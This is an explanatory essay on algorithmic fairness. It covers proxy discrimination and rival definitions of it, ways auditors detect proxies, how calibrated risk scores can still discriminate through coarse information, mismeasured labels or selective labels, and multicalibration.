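A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected attribute and influences the decision. A postcode, a surname, the dialect of a post or how well a benefit claimant writes the official language may be a proxy. Many organisations delete the protected attribute from their data to avoid the argument over group thresholds. The model then cannot directly apply a different rule because of a person's race or sex, but other features may still carry the same information.

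### Why deleting the attribute fails

Adult, a standard research data set taken from the 1994 US census, has a column for each person's relationship to the householder. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) tabulated this column against sex. Of the 19,716 people listed as "husband", all but one are men, and of the 2,331 listed as "wife", all but three are women. Even without the sex column, one can use these two labels to infer the sex of 45% of the people in the data, with four mistakes.

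A learning algorithm can do the same. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) removed sex from the Adult dataset and trained a decision tree to predict who earns more than $50,000. They imagined a bank that lends to people with high predicted incomes. A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, and the first question in this tree was about relationship status.

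Prince and Schwarcz (2020) explain in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that a learning algorithm searches for anything that correlates with the outcome. If sex helps to predict the outcome but is missing from the data, the algorithm uses features that correlate with sex instead. Deleting the most obvious of these features makes the algorithm rely on less obvious ones.

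Prince and Schwarcz consider this almost inevitable when the attribute has predictive value that the remaining features cannot capture more directly, as genetic risk does for a life insurer. The danger is smaller when the attribute is predictive only because it correlates with something measurable. If men make more car insurance claims only because they drive less carefully, sex would not improve predictions once the insurer had a record of how each person drives. Collecting more data can therefore prevent more discrimination by proxy than removing features.

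### Simple and complex proxies

A simple proxy is a single feature that reveals the protected attribute, like relationship status in the Adult data. A complex proxy is a set of features that together reveal it, even if each reveals little by itself.

Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. Suppose 500 of its former pupils are over 45, all of them men, and another 1,000 are younger, half of them women. Having attended the school is weak evidence of sex, since a third of former pupils are women, and being over 45 is no evidence, but the two together show that a person is a man.

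Two features can together determine a protected attribute even if neither reveals anything about it alone. Suppose one column gives the correct sex for a random half of people and the opposite sex for the rest, and a second column records which half each person is in. Neither column is correlated with sex, but together they determine it.

Real data sets contain less extreme combinations. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) trained a model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, leaving out all direct measures of race. They measured how strongly a feature or combination of features was associated with race by its squared correlation with the difference between a community's Black and white population shares. The strongest single feature had a value of 0.73, and a combination of 58 of the 90 features had a value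 of 0.85.

### Rival definitions

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, found that people who condemn proxy discrimination often disagree about what it is. He separates two elements that most definitions share. Capacity is how accurately a feature can recreate the protected attribute, and use is whether the feature's value helps produce the model's output. Face photographs have the capacity to reveal skin colour, but a model trained on them may not use that capacity.

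Tschantz treats both elements as matters of degree and doesn't settle on one definition. The other definitions combine capacity and use in different ways, or add a condition about why the feature is useful.

#### Association and influence

Datta and colleagues look for proxies among the intermediate steps of a model's calculation. A model has proxy use of race if some intermediate result meets two conditions:

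- **Association:** the result predicts race, and race predicts the result.
- **Influence:** changing the result while keeping the other inputs fixed can change the output.

The strict version of the definition requires perfect prediction in both directions. The practical version sets a minimum for each condition. It measures the association between an intermediate result X and an attribute Z by

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z).

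Here H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about X and Z together. The measure is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the probability that a person's decision would change if their intermediate result were replaced with that of a randomly chosen person.

Because prediction must work in both directions, a feature can reveal a protected attribute and still have a low d. Tschantz gives the example of a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, where a locker number reveals its user's sex but can't be predicted from it. If each room has 50 equally used lockers, d is only 0.15 for the locker number but 1 for the room. For Datta and colleagues, the proxy is therefore the step that computes the room from the number.

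The same idea distinguishes between models that all rely on postcodes. Suppose a bank serves two mostly white postcodes and two mostly Black ones. If it lends only in the white postcodes, it uses a proxy for race. If it lends in one white postcode and one Black one, it still uses postcodes but not a proxy, because the rule is unrelated to race. The bank could also disguise the first rule by offering loans to people who have little interest in borrowing, until race and approval are no longer associated. Its decisions would then satisfy demographic parity, but the calculation would still contain a step that identifies race.

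#### Intervening on the proxy

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A proxy is any variable that the protected attribute affects, directly or through other variables, and that the analyst decides to label as a proxy. A predictor R is free of proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if, for all values p and p′,

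P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)).

The expression do(P = p) means setting the proxy P to the value p and letting everything P causes change as a result. This differs from comparing people who already have different values of P, since they may also differ in other ways.

Weerts and colleagues describe an employer that ranks applicants for programming jobs by their experience. Suppose sex affects who studies computer science, a computer science degree adds an average of two years' programming experience, and the employer's model gives three points for each year. Giving a person the degree would raise their score by an average of six points. Under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, the model discriminates through the degree even though the degree isn't one of its inputs. The employer could fix this by adding the degree to the model and subtracting six points from everyone who has it.

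Datta and colleagues' definition leads to the opposite conclusion about each model. The first model doesn't use the degree, so the degree isn't a proxy there. The corrected model does use it, so the degree is a proxy if it is associated strongly enough with sex. Under the causal definition, deleting a proxy is therefore a safe remedy only if the proxy doesn't affect any of the remaining features.

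#### Why the feature is useful

Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a practice that has a disparate impact on a protected class and whose usefulness comes at least partly "from the very fact that it produces a disparate impact".

The second condition can hold because someone intends the harm. In the mid-twentieth century, US banks and insurers refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, because this let them avoid Black customers without mentioning race. The condition can also hold without that intent, if a feature predicts the outcome because the protected attribute does.

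*Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020), a set of slides, gives the example of a car insurer that uses whether someone shops at a men's clothing shop. Suppose 10% of 1,000 men and 6% of 1,000 women make a claim, and shopping habits make no difference within either sex. If 600 of the men and 100 of the women use the shop, 9.4% of its customers make a claim, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. Shopping there predicts claims only because it predicts sex, so it would add nothing to a model that already took sex into account.

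A feature can correlate with two attributes but be a proxy for only one of them. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership helps the insurer predict claims because it indicates genetic risk, so it would probably stop predicting them in a model that included each person's genes, but it would still predict them in one that included race. The insurer is therefore discriminating by proxy on genetics but probably not on race, even though Black customers pay more.

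Weerts and colleagues add an example in which more education makes people less religious and also changes their vocabulary, and a hiring model uses the vocabulary in application letters to predict how qualified people are. Religious applicants may do worse, but Prince and Schwarcz would not count this as proxy discrimination because the vocabulary is useful as a sign of education. Kilbertus and colleagues couldn't call vocabulary a proxy either, because here religion doesn't cause it. Datta and colleagues would find proxy use if vocabulary were associated strongly enough with religion and had enough influence on the prediction.

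### Hard cases

#### A feature that matters in its own right

A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele is associated with race, and it also identifies a cause of sickle-cell anaemia. Tschantz thinks it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict the disease. A definition based on correlation alone would count it as a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz's definition correctly excludes it, because the test is just as useful among people of the same race.

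Many features are partly proxies and partly useful in their own right. Suppose part-time workers make three fewer car insurance claims per hundred drivers than full-time workers, but only one fewer than full-time workers of the same sex. Two-thirds of the difference then comes from sex, and the rest might come from part-time workers driving fewer miles. By Prince and Schwarcz's definition, part-time work is a proxy because it helps predict claims partly through its correlation with sex.

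Deleting the feature would also discard the legitimate part of what it predicts. Prince and Schwarcz suggest requiring models that isolate what the non-suspect features contribute. In this example, the insurer would include sex when estimating the model, but base prices only on the one-claim difference that remains once sex is accounted for. The insurer therefore has to collect data on sex even though it is trying not to use it in pricing.

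However, comparing a feature's weight with and without the protected attribute can mislead. Tschantz considers two features that are exact copies of each other. Ridge regression, a common method that discourages large weights, gives each half the weight that either would get alone. An auditor who started with either feature would conclude that it was a proxy for the other. Deciding which one matters requires knowledge of the subject.

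#### A chance correlation

All 23 people in the Adult data who were born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues warn that this is too few people to establish a firm link between birthplace and recorded race. The risk of finding a false link grows with the number of features tested. An auditor who tested 1,000 unrelated features at the usual 5% significance level would expect to flag about 50. Testing the flagged features again on new data removes most of these false alarms.

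A real correlation may also hold in only some places. Tschantz imagines a feature that is unrelated to race worldwide, strongly related to it in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. Whether a hiring model uses a proxy then depends on where employers use the model, so a test on the developer's national data might not show whether it uses one in Atlanta.

#### A proxy that helps a disadvantaged group

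Suppose a university gives extra points to applicants from neighbourhoods where most residents are Black. Neither Datta and colleagues' measures of association and influence nor the causal definition depends on who benefits. Prince and Schwarcz require harm to a protected class, so under their definition, whether neighbourhood is a proxy depends on whether white applicants count as a protected class.

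In US law, a proxy often has to be justified even when it is used with good intentions, because when places are limited, points that help one group reduce another's chances. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the New Haven fire department decided not to promote anyone after an exam because too few minority candidates qualified. Some of the test-takers sued for discrimination, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour.

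#### The verdicts compared

The table assumes that any association and influence exceed Datta and colleagues' minimums, and that the analyst labels a feature a proxy wherever the causal definition allows it.

| Case | Datta and colleagues | Kilbertus and colleagues | Prince and Schwarcz |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer charges customers of a men's clothing shop more | Proxy use | Proxy discrimination | Proxy discrimination |
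| An employer scores vocabulary, which reflects education | Proxy use | None | None |
| An employer scores experience but ignores the degree that leads to it | None through the degree | Proxy discrimination | Only if sex itself helps to predict performance |
| An employer subtracts the degree's effect on experience | Proxy use | None | Only if sex itself helps to predict performance |
| A doctor predicts sickle-cell anaemia from a genetic test | Proxy use, but easy to justify | Proxy discrimination | None |

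### Does this condemn all prediction?

Almost every useful feature is at least weakly correlated with race, sex or some other protected attribute. Tschantz warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and object to nearly any feature as a proxy. He concludes that any attempt to precisely define and eliminate proxy discrimination must either use an artificially narrow definition or rule out almost all classification. He still finds the term useful as a name for a group of related concerns.

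Setting minimum levels of association and influence reduces the number of features that count as proxies, but no natural cut-off exists. Requiring the feature and the protected attribute to predict each other narrows the set further. Datta and colleagues point out that a large enough set of features will usually predict any protected attribute, so banning one-way prediction would rule out most machine-learned models. These requirements don't determine which of the remaining proxies are acceptable.

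#### Justification

In Datta and colleagues' full definition, a model discriminates by proxy only if it uses a proxy that a person judges inappropriate. Yeom and colleagues let the analyst exempt one feature, such as previous convictions in a model that predicts future crime. They then accept a proxy if it disappears without the exempt feature and is not much more strongly associated with the protected attribute than that feature is.

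Kilbertus and colleagues also consider the opposite approach, which treats every effect of the protected attribute on a decision as suspect unless it passes through a "resolving variable". The University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than men because women applied to more competitive departments. If choice of department is a resolving variable, the difference is acceptable.

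Hardt and colleagues describe two lenders whose data look identical. Kilbertus and colleagues use this example to prove that no purely statistical criterion can always determine whether a predictor discriminates in this sense. An organisation therefore has to defend its account of what causes what, as well as its list of acceptable causes.

#### Necessity

Business necessity, the US defence to a disparate-impact claim, is a weak test for a machine-learned model. The algorithm selects features that predict the outcome, so the employer can nearly always show that they are related to the job. Tschantz reports a stricter proposal by Westreich and Grimmelmann, under which the employer would have to show that its model explains job performance and does not merely correlate with it. An employer who couldn't explain why a feature worked would lose the case.

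Under European law, whether the use of a feature can be justified depends on how closely the feature is tied to the protected attribute. Courts generally allow no justification when the link is "inextricable", as it is between pregnancy and sex, but a looser link can be acceptable if the aim is legitimate and the means are proportionate. Weerts and colleagues discuss a British case in which a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men were worse off, so the rule counted as direct sex discrimination. Weerts and colleagues conclude that courts seem to require a deterministic link before they rule out justification, though no court has said so explicitly. On that reading, most proxies a model finds in data would still be open to justification.

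#### Less discriminatory alternatives

Even a justified proxy may be unnecessary if another model performs equally well with a weaker one. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could over time develop caps on proxy power. It argues that plaintiffs are best placed to look for alternatives, provided they can get the data to test them. Cases are difficult when the alternative gives similar but not identical results, because someone then has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a weaker proxy.

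Where the law already forbids the use of predictive attributes, one of Prince and Schwarcz's proposals is to prohibit all discrimination except on factors that a legislature or regulator has approved. This would avoid an endless search for new proxies, but it would also exclude useful features until someone approved them.

The objection is convincing against a ban on every feature that correlates with a protected attribute, but much weaker against a duty to find the strongest proxies and explain why they are included.

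### How auditors find proxies

#### Predicting the attribute

The simplest method is to measure how well each feature predicts the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues used mutual information, scaled so that 0 means independence and 1 means each variable fully determines the other. Relationship status in the Adult data scored only 0.271 for sex, even though the values "husband" and "wife" identify sex almost perfectly. The score is low because it averages over everyone, and other values, such as "not in family", are weak predictors of sex. Auditors should therefore check individual values as well as the overall score.

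The auditor can look for complex proxies by training a second model to predict the attribute from a set of features. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the one being audited. A linear model, for example, could miss a combination of school and age that a decision tree could find and use.

These tests show only that a classifier could use a feature as a proxy. To check whether it does, the auditor can change that feature in a person's record and see whether the output changes. This is easy when the feature is a single column but hard in a photograph, where the auditor would need to change the person's apparent skin colour and nothing else.

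#### Searching inside the model

Datta and colleagues instead wrote a program that lists the steps in a model's calculation that exceed the minimums for both association and influence. It can also repair the model by replacing part of the calculation with a constant chosen to preserve as much accuracy as possible.

In the income model, the program identified the question about relationship status as a strong proxy for sex. The repair left that question at the top of the tree and replaced a later one about years of education. This brought the influence of the relationship question below the limit, so a bank using the repaired model would have passed the test while still asking about relationship status first.

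In a model trained on 125 Japanese credit applications, the association with sex was 0.005 for the final decisions and 0.020 for the first question, which was about joblessness. Datta and colleagues suggest that a lender might be able to justify that question. Both associations are very small, and a sample of 125 people gives little reason to rely on the difference between them.

For linear models, which add up weighted features, Yeom and colleagues made the search much faster. Their method considers every combination that takes some fraction, from none to all, of each feature's contribution to the score. It measures influence as the combination's variance divided by the variance of the model's output.

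They applied it to a list that Chicago police used to assess people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They didn't have access to the original model, so they trained a copy that explained about 80% of the variation in its scores. The copy contained only weak proxies for race. Among combinations of features with an association of at least 0.05, the strongest had an influence of less than 0.01. Much of the proxy use came from gang membership. In the model of community crime rates, exempting any one feature made little difference because related features formed proxies that were almost as strong.

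These searches require access to the model's internal calculation. Datta and colleagues leave deep neural networks to future work, and their program can miss many weak proxies that are influential only in combination. Two models could make the same decision about every person, and only one be found to use a proxy, because they calculate the decision differently. Examining the calculation helps to expose disguised rules, but a person whom both models refuse is no better off under the one that passes.

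#### Testing for local pockets

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper from November 2026, proposes a test for features that reveal group membership only at certain values. It divides a feature's values into regions, such as ten equal-sized bins, and calculates the group's share of the people in each. The feature is a proxy if the highest share reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the whole population. B is the required strength of evidence, meaning how many times more common the region must be among members of the group than among everyone else. With B at 19, the threshold is 83% for a group that makes up 20% of the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would demand far stronger evidence for the smaller group.

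Sharma tested the method on artificial data in which a group was concentrated in one part of a feature's range. At the strongest setting, the highest share was 0.91, while ordinary correlation was only 0.02. In the Adult data, the test identified "husband", "wife" and countries of birth such as China, India and Vietnam. Mutual information ranked "United States" above those countries as an indicator of Asian or Pacific Islander race.

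The second half of the framework keeps the proxy but adds a correction calculated from the person's other features. Sharma tried this on 2018 census data from California, using education to help predict income. People recorded as "some other race" made up about 12% of the data but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma, just above the 28% threshold for B = 3. One version of the adjustment reduced the highest share to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that education had added.

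The result depends heavily on the choice of B. At the stricter level of 19, the threshold would have been about 72% and education would have passed easily. Even in the region that failed, most people did not belong to the group. The proxy test also does not use the outcome or the model, so it could flag a sickle-cell test whatever a doctor used it for. Sharma considers this an advantage because a company can apply one standard to every feature.

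The framework covers only simple proxies, so it could miss the combination of school and age. The adjustment depends only on features that the final model also receives, so a sufficiently flexible model could learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original proxy. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods, so independent tests on real lending data would be especially useful.

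## How a calibrated score can still discriminate

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that people who audit risk scores usually check that the scores are calibrated within each group. A score can pass this check even when most of its mistakes fall on one group. This can happen when the model has only coarse information about that group, when its label measures the wrong thing, or when the label is more complete for one group than for another.

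### Coarse proxies

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to score fraud risk for 1,000 claimants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 200 in each group are committing fraud. The model uses individual records for group A, such as past earnings and earlier claims. It uses only the district where a person lives for group B, because another agency holds that group's records.

| | Score | Claimants | Fraudulent | Honest |
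|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, suspicious record | 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Group A, ordinary record | 0.05 | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Group B, high-fraud districts | 0.4 | 400 | 160 | 240 |
| Group B, other districts | 0.067 | 600 | 40 | 560 |

The scores are calibrated in both groups. At a threshold of 0.3, the office investigates 200 people from group A and 400 from group B. It misses 40 of the 200 frauds in each group, so the false negative rate is 20% in both. But it investigates 40 of group A's 800 honest claimants and 240 of group B's 800, so the false positive rate is 5% in group A and 30% in group B.

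The impossibility theorems don't explain this gap, because both groups have a base rate of 20%. The model lacks information about group B, which raises the scores of the group's honest members and lowers those of its dishonest members. These two gaps cancel out, so the total unfairness in Elzayn and Goldin's identity is also zero.

Now suppose the office obtains the individual records for group B. The 400 people who scored 0.4 split into 200 who score 0.75 and 200 who score 0.05. The office investigates only the 200 with the higher score, of whom 50 are honest. This spares 190 honest people an investigation and lowers the false positive rate from 30% to 6.25%, but the office also misses ten more frauds, which raises the false negative rate from 20% to 25%.

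Better information leads to more missed frauds in this example because the number of flags in group B has halved. Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, call the new scores a refinement of the old ones, because the new scores of people who shared an old score average to that old score, as 0.75 and 0.05 average to 0.4. They prove that if the number of flags stays the same, a refinement never makes the false positive rate, the false negative rate or precision worse. Suppose the office could investigate only 200 people in group B. With the old scores, it would have to pick them at random from the 400 people with a score of 0.4, and would find 80 frauds and investigate 120 honest people. With individual records, it would find 150 frauds and investigate 50 honest people.

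#### Redlining

The district example resembles redlining. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants. Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in postcodes with more defaults. If the bank scores people by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history, its scores are calibrated within each racial group, and it can use them to turn down nearly all Black applicants. Unlike the benefits office, which used coarse information for only one group, the bank applies the same coarse rule to everyone and still harms Black applicants more.

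Corbett-Davies and Goel count this as discrimination because the bank gives up profitable loans to creditworthy Black applicants. But a developer who neglected to include income would produce the same scores. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) points out that nobody can identify this kind of manipulation from scores and outcomes alone. In the district example, those data show that 160 of the 400 people with a score of 0.4 committed fraud, but not whether the office had records that could distinguish those 160 from the rest.

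Coarse information can also favour the group it describes. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) gives an example in which Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20%. The model sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant 20%. A court that detained everyone with a risk above 30% would detain only Black defendants. Coarse scores are closer to the group's average, so their effect depends on whether that average is above or below the threshold. If the benefits office had used a threshold of 0.5 with the district scores, it would have investigated the same 200 people in group A and nobody in group B.

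A low false positive rate therefore does not prove that a model has good information about a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel demonstrated this with the COMPAS data, using a model of violent reoffending and a detention threshold of 25%. They merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave them their average score. The false positive rates of Black and white defendants became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than chance. At that point, which Black defendants were detained would depend mostly on luck rather than on how dangerous they were.

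Categories such as "low", "medium" and "high" can hide a double standard in a similar way. An agency could set a lower cut-off for "high" for one group and still choose the cut-offs so that each category has the same average risk in both groups. The categories would be calibrated, but the court would detain some people in one group at a level of risk at which it released people in the other.

#### When is coarse information unfair?

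In Brian Hedden's coin example, outcomes were also harder to predict in one room, and he argued that nobody there was treated unfairly. But each coin's label gave its true chance of landing heads, so there was nothing more to learn about it, whereas the benefits office could have learned more about group B. Garg and colleagues distinguish between a group that is inherently less predictable and one about which the developers have lost information, and acknowledge that it can be difficult or impossible to tell the two apart.

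If better information exists, collecting it is a more attractive remedy than equalising error rates, because it spares honest people in group B without harming honest people in group A. However, Corbett-Davies and Goel note that gathering better data takes time and money, and that a few key features often provide most of the predictive power. More detailed records also intrude further on the lives of the people the office already investigates most.

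### The wrong target

A model can discriminate even with detailed information about everyone if its label measures the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem in a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Being selected is a benefit, so the harmful mistake is to overlook a patient who needs the extra care.

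The researchers obtained the tool's scores for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically nominated patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the total cost of their care in the next, on the assumption that expensive patients were the ones who needed help.

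Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with both cost and health. The scores were well calibrated for cost. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But the scores were not well calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse results on tests for diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

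The two results differ because caring for a Black patient cost about $1,800 less a year than caring for a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to evidence that doctors treat Black patients differently and that Black patients trust the health system less. Any accurate prediction of cost would therefore understate how ill Black patients were. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing" in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*.

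#### How much difference would a better target make?

To measure the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but a new label would have had a smaller effect. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on the hospital's data, and tested them on patients whom they had held back:

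| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, although the features and type of training stayed the same. The model that predicted chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was the programme's purpose.

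#### What happened afterwards

The tool's maker, Optum, repeated the analysis on its national data set of about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then tried a label that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, on 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared. They told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the regulators objected to Impact Pro's reliance on "historic spending" because white patients had had greater access to care.

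According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", arguing that the cost model was only one of many factors in choosing patients and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. The hospital's data offer limited support for this defence. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could explain, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

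The consulting firm Milliman (2020) applied the study's definition of bias to two of its own diagnosis-based models for Medicare patients and found no sign of racial bias.

### Selective labels

A label can measure the right thing but be missing for many people. A lender only finds out whether someone repays if it makes the loan, a court only finds out whether a defendant reoffends if it releases them, and a benefits office finds most frauds only by investigating. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

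Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 claimants, of whom 100 commit fraud. Investigators check a random 800 claimants from group A and a random 400 from group B, and recognise every fraud they see. They find 80 frauds in group A and 40 in group B, and the office records everyone else as honest. A calibrated score averages to the group's recorded base rate, so any model calibrated to these records must give group A an average score of 0.08 and group B an average of 0.04. It rates group A as twice as risky, although both groups commit fraud at the same rate.

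To see whom this harms, suppose that 200 people in each group have incomplete paperwork, and that these 200 commit 80 of their group's 100 frauds.

| | True fraud rate, both groups | Recorded rate, group A | Recorded rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete paperwork | 40% | 32% | 16% |
| Complete paperwork | 2.5% | 2% | 1% |

If the model can distinguish the groups, directly or through a proxy, it will learn the recorded rates as its scores. At a threshold of 0.3, the office investigates all 200 people with incomplete paperwork in group A and none of those in group B. The 200 include 120 of group A's 900 honest claimants, so the false positive rate is 13% in group A and zero in group B.

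The score is perfectly calibrated against the records. An auditor would find unequal error rates but might attribute them to the different recorded base rates. A model that reproduced the records exactly would also pass the error-rate tests, like the model that copied moderators' misreadings of slang, but it would miss 20% of group A's real frauds and 60% of group B's. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that a classifier can satisfy calibration or equalised odds and still preserve a bias in the recorded outcomes.

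A model that treats the groups correctly can even fail the calibration test. If the model couldn't distinguish between the groups, it would give everyone with incomplete paperwork a score of 0.24. But the recorded fraud rates at that score would be 32% for group A and 16% for the other group, so group A's scores would appear too low. Adjusting the scores to match the records would create the disparity.

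Corbett-Davies and Goel regard flawed labels, meaning errors in the recorded outcomes that a model is trained to predict, as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Flawed features are easier to deal with. If police arrest Black people for drug offences more often than white people who commit the same offences, a model that includes race can learn to give such arrests less weight for Black defendants. But this works only if the labels are accurate. If they aren't, including race can help the model learn their errors.

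#### Feedback

The problem can grow when the office uses the model's flags to choose whom to investigate next. In the second year, the office investigates the 200 people flagged in group A and finds 80 frauds. It finds none in group B because it investigates nobody there. The fraud rate among the people flagged is 40%, higher than the 32% the model predicted, so the office might conclude that the model underestimated fraud in group A. If it retrains the model on the second year's records and again counts everyone it did not investigate as honest, the model will learn to predict no fraud in group B.

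A less extreme rule can preserve the imbalance indefinitely. Suppose the office makes 1,200 random checks every year and divides them between the groups in proportion to the frauds it found the year before. After finding 80 and 40, it makes 800 checks in group A and 400 in group B, and finds 80 and 40 again, which seems to justify the same division the next year. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite Lum and Isaac's account of the same problem in policing, where officers go to places with more recorded crime and so record more crime there.

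#### Recovering the missing outcomes

In the first year, the office could have avoided the error by recording which claims it had checked. Investigators found fraud in 80 of 800 checked claims in group A and 40 of 400 in group B, a rate of 10% in both. These rates can be used to estimate fraud among all claims in each group because the investigators chose claims at random within each group. If they had picked the claims that looked most suspicious, the rate among checked claims would be a poor estimate of the rate among the others.

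*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore calls it naive to measure disparity only among people whose outcomes the decision-maker has seen. It studies how errors in a second model, which predicts the missing outcomes, distort the measured disparity. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that measuring accuracy on observed outcomes alone may overstate it where it matters most, for instance if the people a court denied bail would not have reoffended. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest using the randomness in human decisions, since a strict judge may detain someone a lenient judge would have released.

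The most direct solution is to reserve some investigations for claims chosen at random. If the office checked 500 from each group, it would expect to find about 50 frauds in each, and could see that the recorded difference was false. But it would also inconvenience about 900 honest people.

### Multicalibration

The benefits office could give 400 very different people in group B the same score because its scores only had to be calibrated for the group as a whole. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed multicalibration to prevent this. This stronger condition requires scores to be calibrated within each of many subgroups, which may overlap.

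Let C be the collection of subgroups and α a small tolerance. A model is α-multicalibrated if, for every subgroup S in C and every score v,

**|v − share of positives among members of S with score v| ≤ α**

The full definition allows exceptions for scores that very few members of a subgroup receive. C might contain every subgroup defined by four attributes, or every subgroup that a small decision tree can pick out. The definitions of these subgroups need not use any protected attribute. Calibration on every possible set of people would require perfect prediction, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit C to sets that a computation of bounded complexity can identify from the data.

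#### How the algorithm works

The algorithm starts with any model and repeats two steps:

1. Search C for a subgroup and a score at which the outcomes differ from the score by more than the tolerance.
2. Shift the scores of those people to match their outcomes.

The procedure stops when it finds no more violations. In the district example, it might find that only 5% of the people in group B with a score of 0.4 and an ordinary individual record commit fraud. It then lowers their scores to 0.05. Of the 200 people who still have a score of 0.4, 75% commit fraud, so it raises their scores to 0.75.

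Each correction reduces the mean squared error by the share of people it affects times the square of the shift. Here, each shift of 0.35 affects a tenth of all claimants, so it reduces the error by 0.1 × 0.35², or about 0.012. The error can't fall below zero, so the algorithm must eventually stop. Because each correction reduces the error, multicalibration sacrifices almost no accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated model can come within 6α of the mean squared error of the best model in any comparison set.

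#### Practical limits

Searching the subgroups takes the most computation. The basic algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of subgroups, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that in general the task is as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists consider very difficult. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the experiments with one leading method used at most three attributes, which gave about 14 to 28 subgroups.

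Small subgroups are also difficult to check. Some versions of the test multiply a subgroup's error by its share of the population. If 20 of 2,000 claimants had scores that were wrong by 0.35, the weighted error would be only 0.0035 and would pass with a tolerance of 0.01. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the unweighted error of the worst subgroup. But small subgroups can have large unweighted errors by chance. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found that metrics which didn't account for chance were mostly noise. With that adjustment, they usually revealed miscalibration that a check on the whole population missed.

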